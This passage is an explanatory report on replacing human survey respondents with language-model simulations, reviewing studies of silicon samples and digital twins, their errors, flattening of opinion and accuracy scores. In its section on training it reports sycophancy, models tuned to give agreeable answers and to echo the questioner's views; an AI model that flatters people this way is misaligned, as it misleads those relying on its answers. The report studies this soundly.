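# Limits of simulation as a substitute for human judgement in social policy and value elicitation

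## What does it mean to let a simulation answer for people?

Governments, polling firms and researchers have long questioned samples of people to learn what a population thinks, values or would do. They can now put the same questions to a computer program that answers in the people's place. Names for this practice include silicon sampling, synthetic polling and synthetic users. It matters for social policy, where officials want to know how the public will react to a policy, and for value elicitation, which means any procedure for finding out what people care about and how they weigh it.

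Suppose a ministry plans to pay more child benefit for children under five and to fund this by paying less for children over eleven. Its officials want to know whether parents would accept the change. They could ask 1,000 parents, which takes weeks and a survey contract, or ask 1,000 simulated parents and have a table of percentages the same afternoon. Either way, the target population, meaning the real people the ministry wants to draw conclusions about, is parents in general. The two tables can look identical, down to the breakdown by region and income, even though no parent answered the simulated survey.

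### Three families of simulation

Ministries simulated their citizens long before language models existed. To assess a benefit reform, they usually use microsimulation, which takes records of thousands of real households, including their incomes, rents and children's ages, and calculates each household's taxes and benefits under the current law and under the reform. A family with a toddler and a twelve-year-old might gain £10 a week for one child and lose £10 for the other. Analysts weight each household by the number of similar ones in the country, then add up the differences to estimate the reform's cost and identify who gains and loses. EUROMOD, which covers the countries of the European Union, works this way. Basic microsimulation doesn't include what the family thinks of this trade-off, though economists often add an estimate of how people will change their working hours.

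Agent-based models add behaviour. The modeller writes a rule for each agent, runs many agents together and observes the resulting pattern. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model of segregation, agents move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and even mild preferences produce sharply divided towns. For child benefit, a modeller could give each simulated parent an opinion based on the family's gain or loss, then let it drift towards the opinions of other parents at the school gate. The model might show how fast a minority of parents angry about their losses could win over the rest, but the modeller would have assumed both that opinions drift this way and how fast they do so.

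With a language model, the researcher describes a person instead of writing a rule. The model then continues the text as that person might, using what it has learned from an enormous body of text about how words follow one another. A model that answers in this way is a simulated respondent, and a set of them that matches the make-up of a population is a silicon sample. The different kinds of simulation can be combined. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work that gave language models a memory and the ability to plan, and let them interact as agents. Still, only a language model can take a new question in ordinary words and return something that looks like a person's answer, so the argument about replacing human respondents is mostly about language models.

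### From a persona prompt to a percentage

The text that tells the model which person to answer as is the persona prompt. An invented one for the ministry's case could run:

> I am 34 and live in Leeds with my partner and our two children, aged three and twelve. I work part-time at a dental practice. Together we earn about £38,000 a year. I voted Labour at the last election. The government plans to pay more child benefit for children under five and less for children over eleven. Asked whether I support the plan, oppose it or have no view, I reply that I

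At this point the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Say it gives 0.47 to "support", 0.28 to "oppose" and 0.15 to "have", as in "have no view", and spreads the remaining 0.10 over words that don't answer the question. The researcher drops that 0.10 and rescales the other three probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. A random draw with those probabilities then picks the answer, so the simulated mother may support the plan on one run and oppose it on the next.

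The officials repeat this with other profiles. As Morris noted in *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025), a popular method is to take the traits from a real person instead of inventing them. To keep the sum short, suppose the sample held only three kinds of parent, in equal numbers:

| Simulated parent | Probability of "support" |
|---|---|
| Mother in Leeds, children aged three and twelve | 0.52 |
| Father in Cardiff, two teenagers | 0.20 |
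| Single mother in Hull, one baby | 0.75 |

The average is 0.49, so 1,000 draws will produce about 490 supporters and the ministry's table will show "49% support". If the officials run the simulation again, the figure will move by a percentage point or two, because the standard deviation of the count is about 14.

Small choices in the procedure can change the result considerably. If the officials had recorded each parent's most likely answer instead of drawing one at random, two of the three kinds of parent would have counted as supporters every time, and the table would have shown 67% support. Other researchers don't look at the underlying probabilities and instead ask the model to write down either one answer or a whole distribution. Chen and colleagues ran their tests in both formats.

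Real projects use much fuller profiles. In 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US organisation that surveys a large panel of randomly selected adults, built a simulated poll out of digital twins, which are simulated respondents each made from the data of one real, identifiable person. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each profile held the panel member's demographics, turnout and vote choice in 2022 and 2024, and 71 further variables from an earlier survey, such as whether the person thinks most people can be trusted. The researchers also prompted a second model to write, as a social-science expert would, what the profile implied but did not state. The twin then took the questionnaire one question at a time, and each answer was added to the prompt so that later answers would fit earlier ones. Twins of panel members who had taken the survey in Spanish also took it in Spanish.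 The researchers could then apply survey weights, as they would with people.

The "point or two" of random movement still measures only the luck of the draw. With a million draws it would nearly vanish, but the 49% would be just as far from the views of real parents. The polling-average site 50+1 gives a related reason for leaving synthetic polls out of its averages. It says that a real poll has a finite set of actual respondents, so a statistician can measure its uncertainty, while simulated output does not have that kind of error structure.

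### The first silicon samples

The language-model version goes back only to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. Language models were often criticised for reproducing the prejudices of the text they learn from. The paper argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases rather than one, and that the right description of a person would elicit the bias of that person's group. It called this property algorithmic fidelity, defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups.

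Their recipe for a sample follows from a short formula. Write $V$ for a vote and $b$ for a backstory, the first-person description that serves as persona prompt. Then

$$P(V)=\sum_b P(V\mid b)\,P(b)$$

On its own, GPT-3 supplies both factors, and its mix of backstories, $P(b)$, comes from the internet rather than the electorate. Argyle and colleagues instead took the backstories from participants in a national survey and used GPT-3 only for $P(V\mid b)$, the vote given the person. This corrects only the mix of backstories. If the model gets the vote wrong for a given kind of person, the error will carry into the total even when the sample is perfectly balanced.

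The researchers' benchmark for checking the simulated answers was the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey of US public opinion, in its 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves. Each backstory gave a participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other facts, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then recorded the probability the model gave to each candidate's name, treating different spellings as one answer. The model put the Republican share at 39.1% for 2012, compared with 40.4% among the survey's participants, and at 43.2% for 2016, compared with 47.7%. The 2020 election came after GPT-3's knowledge cutoff, the date after which a language model has no training data. For that year the model gave 47.2%, compared with 41.2%. The candidate the model rated likelier matched the participant's reported vote in 85%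 to 89% of cases.

This was a striking result for its time, and much of the later enthusiasm rests on it. But the backstories included party identification, which by itself predicts most American votes. GPT-3 matched 97% of votes among strong partisans but only 53% among pure independents in 2020, barely better than a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues reasonably answer that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but independents are also the voters a campaign would most like to know about. The estimate of one candidate's share in 2020 was also off by six points, which means the gap between the two candidates was off by twelve.

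The paper's claims were narrower than its reputation. Argyle and colleagues did not expect the model to match individuals, confined their evidence to US politics, and mostly recommended silicon samples for trying out questions and hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They also wrote that, once researchers had established fidelity in a domain, they could use such models "prior to or in the absence of human data", and the commercial market has grown up around use in the absence of human data.

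### What a human answer does

The ministry can use real parents' answers in more than one way, most obviously for prediction. If 60% of a good sample oppose the cut for older children, roughly 60% of all parents would say the same. The answers may also help forecast how many parents will complain to their MP or change their vote.

A parent who opposes the plan is also stating, for herself, what matters to her and how much. Given the chance, she may add that the money for the twelve-year-old pays for the school bus. In a consultation or a referendum, her answer also gives or withholds consent, so her "no" is a refusal even if every analyst had expected a "yes".

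Suppose the ministry's simulated table exactly matched a survey of real parents. The officials would know what parents would say, even though no parent had said it. A defender of substitution can reply that little is lost, because the point of hearing from parents is to inform the minister, and an accurate model does that sooner and more cheaply. That reply seems right for some questions. If the ministry only wants to know which of two leaflets will confuse people, an accurate prediction is enough.

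The case for simulation is weaker where the answer is supposed to show what people value. Some parents in any survey will take three seconds to say "support" about a trade-off they have never considered. A perfect simulation would reproduce that hasty answer, but we still wouldn't know whether it reflects what those parents care about. Simulation also raises the question of who gets to speak. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who heads the centre's work on methods, grants that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that polling would still be about asking real people and that polls give the public a voice.

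The gap between a simulated answer and a real one is wider for consent. A surgeon who could foresee with certainty that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask. This objection to simulation is limited, because an ordinary survey does not obtain the public's consent either. The 1,000 parents in the sample have no mandate from the millions outside it. A human survey does differ from a simulation in that its respondents could have refused to take part. Whether that gives its result any authority over a public decision is a separate question from how accurate the result is.

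### Who uses simulated respondents, and why

Most current users want predictions. Market researchers adopted simulation early, and the large polling companies have followed. Key reports in *It's kind of like magic* (2026) that YouGov bought Yabble, a New Zealand pioneer of synthetic responses, in 2024, and that Savanta now rents out "Virtual Personas". YouGov (2026) also markets digital twins. Political campaigns are customers too. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups as a new campaign tool in a US midterm year, and Key describes a British firm, Prime Radiant, that is developing simulated voters to suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street.

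Some of this output has reached the public without being labelled as simulated. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, but the finding came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru that used language models in place of people. Around the same time, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so AI agents made up nearly a quarter of its sample.

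The most obvious reason to use simulated respondents is that they cost less. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, The Conway Daily Sun reports, and response rates have fallen, so pollsters must approach more people for each completed interview. The political scientist James Bisbee, a critic of simulated samples, told Mother Jones that accurate polling gets harder and more expensive every year. By contrast, Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for the GPT-3 part of one of their studies. The saving shrinks as the method becomes more elaborate. Pew Research Center ran one of its 2026 replications on only 6,700 panel members because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for the twins.

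Speed matters as much, and so does access to people whom no panel covers. A consultant quoted in AdExchanger's *StatSocial's New AI Tool Digital Twins Is Helping Shepherd* works on audiences so specialised that "No one has these panels". Being able to simulate such groups is a real advantage, but nobody can check the simulation of a group that can't be surveyed.

Secrecy is another motive for governments. British ministers tend to test public reaction to Budget measures by leaking them, which is embarrassing if they then retreat. With a simulated public, they could test the measures without disclosing them. Key notes a report that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. In Singapore, the government's technology agency has built a tool called Echo that shows officials how several simulated citizens might react to a draft announcement.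 GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* gives the example of a wage subsidy in a sample Budget message. The simulated small-business owner objected to costs and red tape, while another persona, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the three years of funding ran out. The agency built these personas from transcripts of real focus groups, which can take months to organise and analyse, and it tells officials to treat the output as hypotheses to take into the next focus group.

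That is more cautious than the sales talk, and seems closer to the views of policy users. Jon Nash, a co-founder of Prime Radiant, told Key that in policy work there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic", because officials need evidence that nobody can pick apart. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the US pollsters' professional association, is similarly cautious. It describes the use of AI to collect survey data as still relatively uncommon, and warns of particularly serious risks when synthetic responses are used beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's own trial the twins did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

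## How far do simulated answers differ from a population's, and why?

A ministry that reads "49% support" in a simulated table needs to know how far the real percentage is likely to be from 49. A trial published by Pew Research Center in September 2026 is one of the fullest attempts to measure that difference for a whole country. Pew isn't a neutral party, because its own work consists of interviewing people. But unlike most testers, it had real answers from the same people whose digital twins it was questioning.

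### Pew's test of digital twins

Pew Research Center replicated three surveys of its panel with simulated twins of the panelists, using 6,700 twins for the January 2026 survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Most of the questions were about politics. Each twin received the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart. The March and April replications started the day after the real surveys closed, so opinion had little time to change. The January replication took place some weeks after the real survey, and the researchers used it to try out different set-ups.

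To score a question, they took the gap between the human and the simulated percentage for each answer, ignored its sign and averaged the gaps. For example, one question asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes President Trump. Pew Research Center gives these results:

| Answer | US adults | Twins | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 16% | 5% | 11 |
| Fairly well | 22% | 48% | 26 |
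| Not too well | 21% | 44% | 23 |
| Not at all well | 40% | 3% | 37 |

The gaps on this question average about 24 points, which makes it one of the worse ones. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports an average error of 12.4 points across the trial's nearly 300 questions, and an error above 15 points on about 28% of them.

An error of 12 points on a yes-or-no question can turn a 56% majority into a 44% minority. If the ministry's simulated parents were as accurate as Pew's twins, its result of 49% would be consistent with a clear majority of real parents on either side. Some rows of the table would be less accurate than the total. The twins' average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults.

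The twins also failed to reflect a fall in Trump's approval rating. In January 2026, 37% of US adults approved of his performance, and by April only 34% did. Pew Research Center found that 46% of the twins approved both times, close to the real figure from February 2025. The twins of Democrats were nearly right, but 88% of Republicans' twins approved both times, while approval among real Republicans had fallen to 72% and then 69%. The twins' overall figure was nine points too high in January and twelve in April, whereas reusing the real figure from the previous autumn, 40%, would have given errors of three and six points.

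### Too much agreement

On some questions, the twins' answers were much more uniform than the public's, which an average error doesn't show. Asked whether the United States or China gains more from trade between them, 98% of twins chose China, compared with 42% of real adults. The other adults were split between the United States (10%), both equally (24%) and not sure (19%), with a few giving no answer. Pew Research Center found that 100% of twins agreed that China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62% of real adults.

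Flattening is the loss, in simulated answers, of differences found among real people, and it affected many questions. Human respondents chose every available answer at least once, but on 47% of the questions the simulated twins left at least one answer unchosen. Rare answers nearly disappeared even on personal questions unrelated to party politics. No twin reported sleeping four hours a night or less, or ten hours or more, though 7% of people report one or the other. About 13% of adults have visited ten or more foreign countries, but only 1% of twins said they had.

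In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" 16% of the time when an opinion question offered it, compared with 4% for their simulated twins. The twins were also too well informed. Only 52% of adults correctly identified freedom of the press as a First Amendment guarantee, compared with 98% of twins, even though the model had been told that ignorance and mistakes would be realistic.

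For social policy, understating the variation in opinion may matter more than getting the average wrong. Suppose a tenth of parents are furious about the cut for older children and a quarter haven't heard of it. Officials would plan differently for that public than for one in which almost everyone is mildly opposed, but a simulated sample that understates the variation would show them only mild opposition.

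### Two models, two publics

Pew ran the January survey on two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but the publics they produced were very different. These figures come from Pew Research Center:

| View | US adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69% | 70% | 100% |
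| Their side has been losing more than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale and Opus 4.6 answers in the middle, whatever the scale measured. A campaign using GPT-5.1 would have concluded that almost all of Trump's voters were devoted to him, while one using Opus 4.6 would have concluded that half were lukewarm. The models also gave opposite answers on whether most Republicans liked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In Opus 4.6's simulation, 85% of Republicans viewed him favourably, while in GPT-5.1's, 63% viewed him unfavourably. In reality, 74% viewed him favourably.

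GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6 did well on almost entirely different questions, and no subject stood out as a strength of either, so a user could not choose between them by subject. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one of the models came within five points, ranging from having a retirement account to the policing of crime suspects. I can't imagine a user guessing that list in advance.

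### Newer models and another country

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Each persona prompt listed 14 facts, such as age, religion, ethnicity, home language and job. They ran every persona 30 times on 27 questions, eight about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

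Because the answer scales differed in length, each gap between the simulated and human averages was divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. The overall gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, described in the study as moderately faithful. It was larger for immigration (0.6 when the questions were asked in separate batches) than for ethics (0.3). On seven of the ethical questions, including benefit fraud and theft, the simulated average was 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, so practically every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer, "never justifiable". Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51 on benefit fraud. Simulated Singaporeans were more accepting of divorce than real ones, averaging 6.02 against 4.14.

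In South Korea, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) found errors of 14 to 19 points for the use of digital services. It tested a Korean-built model and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is also newer than Pew's models. Together, these studies show that large errors and flattening persist in models newer than the ones Pew tested, but none of them repeated Pew's questions, so they can't show whether newer models would have scored better on those.

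### The 2026 midterms

Past elections are a weak test because their results may be in a model's training data. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Polling Without People* by simulating voters for the House of Representatives during the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read, then had them decide whether to vote and for whom. They combined the results into a national figure using multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates the vote of each type of voter and weights each type by its numbers in the population.

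The simulated voters favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail had moved the estimate in the direction the polls suggested, but overshot by 10 points. The comparison is with polls, which can also be wrong, rather than with votes. Jonaitis and colleagues don't claim to have settled how well the method predicts, and they say leftward bias remains a problem.

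A test against actual votes comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 competitive races, frozen five weeks before election day. For each state the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a model of the electorate and had GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, supply the probability of each vote. They then compared the forecasts, and polling averages of the same date, with preliminary returns:

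| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average tilt towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The simulation and the polls performed much more similarly than the report's title suggests. With only fourteen races, correctly calling one more winner could be luck. After subtracting each method's average tilt, the remaining race-by-race error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation also relied on human data, because Verasight had matched its model of the electorate to the 2024 results and to Pew's figures for party identification.

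The simulations in the two midterm tests erred in opposite directions. Jonaitis and colleagues' simulated voters were ten points more Democratic than the polls, while Verasight's were nearly six points more Republican than the election results. The tests covered different offices and used different procedures, but a user can't assume that simulated voters lean left and subtract a fixed amount.

### Human surveys miss too

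Defenders of simulation can fairly object that these tests hold it to a standard many human surveys don't meet. Pollsters now struggle with people who click through online questionnaires at random or lie about who they are. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, counts fake respondents among the reasons the election was hard to poll. The problem is worst in opt-in surveys, which anyone can join. Atske (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably.

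The resulting errors can be as bad as the twins' typical ones. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, 3% did. Keeter (2024) uses this case in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* to show how such a poll can unintentionally mislead the public about a sensitive subject.

So the fair comparison depends on what the ministry would otherwise buy. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) checked several human samples against benchmarks such as official statistics and found an average error of 2.6 points for panels recruited at random and 5.8 for opt-in samples. Its questions differed from those in the twin trial, but 12.4 points is still about twice the error of the cheaper opt-in samples. It is also far too large to be explained by errors in Pew's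 panel.

### Who wrote the training text

Several causes produce these errors, and they call for different remedies. The most basic is that a language model learns from people whose writing ends up in its training data. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put about 1,500 questions from Pew's surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The general mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models reflected worst. Those models are long obsolete, but the study set the pattern for later tests.

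In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the text a model is trained on, which comparing finished models can't separate from the effects of the rest of their training. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model, further on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans, then prompted both for opinions on the same public figures and social groups. The two copies gave different answers, and because they had started out identical, the difference must have come from the text. The answers also matched the views of each party's supporters in a national survey much better than those from the baseline methods did.

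The Singapore results probably contain an example of this effect. Real respondents mostly disagreed that immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the simulated average was 1.76. Singapore has a policy of not accepting refugees, which residents probably know, but most English writing about immigration and asylum concerns countries that do accept them. Lam and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which found that simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

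The experiment with tweets suggests that developers can reduce this fault by adding text from neglected groups. This only works for groups whose members have written something to add. A parent who never posts about child benefit contributes nothing to the training data on it, however strong her view.

### Training that rewards agreeable answers

After a model has learned from text, its developer usually tunes it with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the standard formulation, the ideal result of this tuning for an answer $y$ is

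$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is a score learned from people's preferences, and $\beta$ sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. Suppose 30% of a group hold an opinion that most readers dislike, and the untuned model reproduces that share. If the disliked answer scores $2\beta$ lower than the alternative, its odds fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share drops from 30% to about 5.5%. The tuning objective rewards answers that people like to read and has no term for how many people in a population would give them.

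Santurkar and colleagues could observe the effect of tuning because they tested nine models, some tuned and some untuned. The untuned models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The tuned models' answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, who resemble the workers whose feedback trained the models. One tuned model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, so they almost never reflected the minority view.

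In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that answers in existing human preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the views of the user who had asked. In a survey, a habit of pleasing the questioner could lead a model to agree with whatever statement the question contains. Kim and Cho found a pattern consistent with this in the Korean-built model, but not in Gemini, whose errors looked more like age stereotyping.

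The simulated Singaporeans' total rejection of benefit fraud also fits this explanation, since a developer is unlikely to want an assistant that excuses fraud. Some real people do excuse it, at least a little, and a ministry designing a benefit has to account for them.

### Portraits of a group

Persona prompts are meant to correct for these differences, but they introduce another problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that online text rarely states who wrote it. The phrase "a blind person", for example, appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors. A prompt containing that phrase may therefore lead the model to answer with a sighted person's idea of blindness.

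Wang and colleagues compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 participants, covering 16 demographic identities. Some participants belonged to the group in question and answered as themselves, while outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers, which suggests that the models had not learned what members think. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower variation to the training objective, which favours the most likely continuation and so pulls answers towards what is typical of the group.

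Some remedies reduced these faults without removing them. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name common in the group made the portraits less like an outsider's, and raising the randomness of the output made them more varied. The four models are old by now, but a newer one seems to show the same fault in Pew's twins of Republicans. About nine in ten of the twins approved of the US strikes on Iran in 2026 and were confident that Trump could make good decisions about Iran, compared with about two-thirds of real Republicans.

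Pew's twins were off by 12 points on average, even though they had detailed profiles, which should make them more accurate than personas based on a label. Simulations don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Verasight found that its simulated voters got the direction of most differences right but made them too small. Pew and Verasight recorded answers differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Verasight used the probability of each vote, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Republican counted as 0.6 of a Republican vote. Each of Pew's twins had to give one answer, and a model that keeps choosing the likely answer will turn a 60% tendency into near unanimity.

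### Wording and the order of options

Simulated answers also depend on features of the question that have nothing to do with opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households, to 43 models. Many of the models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. The researchers averaged out this bias by shuffling the options so that each answer appeared under each letter equally often. The models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, regardless of model size.

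This undercut some earlier findings about whom models represent, because a model that answers almost at random will seem to agree best with whichever group is most evenly divided. The study mainly concerns models answering without a persona, and the 2026 problem is closer to the opposite of random answering, since nearly every twin gave the same answer. But the study showed that a researcher who uses only one order of options can't tell whether a model is expressing an opinion or just tends to pick option A.

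In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used persona prompts to have ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups as various Americans would. The average ratings were close to those in a national survey, but the individual ratings varied too little, and small changes in the prompt shifted them. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months, because companies can change their commercial models at any time. Human poll results can also change in three months, but usually because public opinion has changed.

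Sensitivity to option order is the easiest of these faults to deal with, because shuffling the options takes almost no effort. Pew gave each twin the same random order as its human counterpart. Sensitivity to the rest of the prompt has lasted longer. When Lam and colleagues put all their questions into one prompt instead of several, the simulated average on the 0-to-2 scale fell from 1.76 to 1.30 for asylum and from 1.51 to 1.08 for whether immigration reduces crime. The overall error barely changed, so a researcher looking only at that figure would have missed these shifts.

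People are also sensitive to wording and order, and survey designers have spent decades learning to allow for it. Kim and Cho cite work in which models reacted to changes in wording differently from people, so that experience doesn't necessarily apply to models.

### Events after the knowledge cutoff

The conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of the models in Pew Research Center's trial. Approval of the US strikes was 48% among the simulated twins, compared with 36% among real adults. The twins also underestimated how many Republicans accept immigration officers covering their faces at work, at 35% compared with 67% among real Republicans. If the models had exaggerated Republicans' party loyalty, they would have overestimated acceptance, so missing context is the likelier explanation for this error.

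Pew's results suggest that the model's training cutoff does not cause most of the error, so newer training data alone would probably not fix it. The trial included more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years, and their average error was 12 points, the same as for the trial as a whole. The error was no smaller on questions where opinion had hardly changed. The Singapore study also suggests that the cutoff is not the main cause. Its human answers dated from 2017 to 2022 and the prompt told the model that the year was 2020, but the model dated from 2026, so it did not lack later news.

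Researchers can also put recent news into the prompt. Jonaitis and colleagues tested the effect of this by randomly assigning their personas either to form a judgement from news or to answer without any. The personas with news gave the Democrats a larger margin, though the uncertainty was substantial. The overall estimate was already ten points more Democratic than the polls, so a lack of news can't have been the main source of its error.

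### How much can better methods fix?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for optimism in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They acknowledge five kinds of fault: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, "alienness" (answers that look human but are produced in an inhuman way) and poor generalisation to new situations. They argue that all five are tractable, and recommend prompts rich in context and further training on social-science data. For now, they endorse simulation only for pilot and exploratory studies, while some vendors offer it for much wider use.

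There is evidence that training is part of the cause. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on how many people in each group had given each answer to thousands of survey questions. This addresses the cause directly, because the training now rewards accurate predictions of the minority's share. It reduced the gap between simulated and human answers by up to 46% compared with the baselines, and the improvement extended to surveys and groups outside the training data. A 46% reduction in Pew's error would leave about 6.7 points, close to the 5.8 that Mercer and Lau found for opt-in samples. The studies measured error differently, so this is only a rough guide to what might be possible.

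Pew Research Center chose twins because they show where a simulation fails and allow the usual breakdowns by group, but it notes that asking a model directly for a group's percentages generally gives more accurate totals than adding up twins. A ministry that wants a single national figure might therefore do somewhat better than 12 points by asking directly.

Flattening has been harder to reduce with prompting alone. It appeared in Santurkar and colleagues' tuned models, in Bisbee and colleagues' ratings, in Pew's twins and in GPT-5.4's answers. Independents have also remained difficult to simulate. GPT-3 struggled to predict their votes, and GPT-6 Sol made its largest errors among independents, the young and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

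## Can a simulation stand in for one particular person?

When Pew added up the answers of thousands of digital twins, answers that overstated support for a policy could cancel out answers that understated it. Some supporters of the method also hope that the twin of a particular mother in Leeds will answer a new question as she would. The ministry could then interview its parents once and question their twins for years, or fill in answers for people who had dropped out of a panel. To check whether this works, researchers have to compare each twin's answers with those of the person it simulates, question by question.

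### From an interview to a twin

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), for which Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours, following a fixed script on their life story and views of society and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

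Building a twin this way takes no extra training. The researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt that told the model to imitate the person, with at most four survey questions. Other twins received the person's answers to the rest of the survey, either instead of the interview or alongside it. The researchers always withheld the answer the twin had to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The 2024 version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A 2026 revision reran the twins on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added tougher comparisons.

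In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, they said something the model could use to infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had little evidence except what similar people tend to say.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of an interview. Over four waves, 2,058 Americans spent nearly two and a half hours each answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and handling of money. The researchers held back 88 questions from classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of prices, and wrote the other answers into the prompt as plain text. In the last wave, the same people answered the 88 questions again.

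### What a score of 85% means

Park and colleagues originally reported a score of 85% for their twins on the General Social Survey, and Toubia and colleagues reported about 88% on their own questions. Both numbers are easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% is a normalised figure, not the share of answers the twins got right.

Normalised accuracy is the twin's agreement with the person, divided by the person's agreement with herself when she answers again. Suppose a twin matches 68 of the mother's 100 answers, and she repeats 80 of them two weeks later. The twin's score is 68/80, or 0.85. Dividing allows for people's inconsistency, since it would be unfair to blame a twin for missing an answer that the mother wouldn't give twice.

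But the score can overstate how well the twin represents this particular mother. Suppose someone who knows nothing about her guesses the most common answer to every question and matches 60 of her answers. That guesser scores 60/80, or 0.75. The twin's 0.85 represents only eight more matches than the guesser's, out of a possible twenty.

The score can also exceed 1.00. If a parent says "support" four times out of five, at random, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time. A twin that always says "support" will match 80% of her answers and score 1.18 (80 divided by 68).

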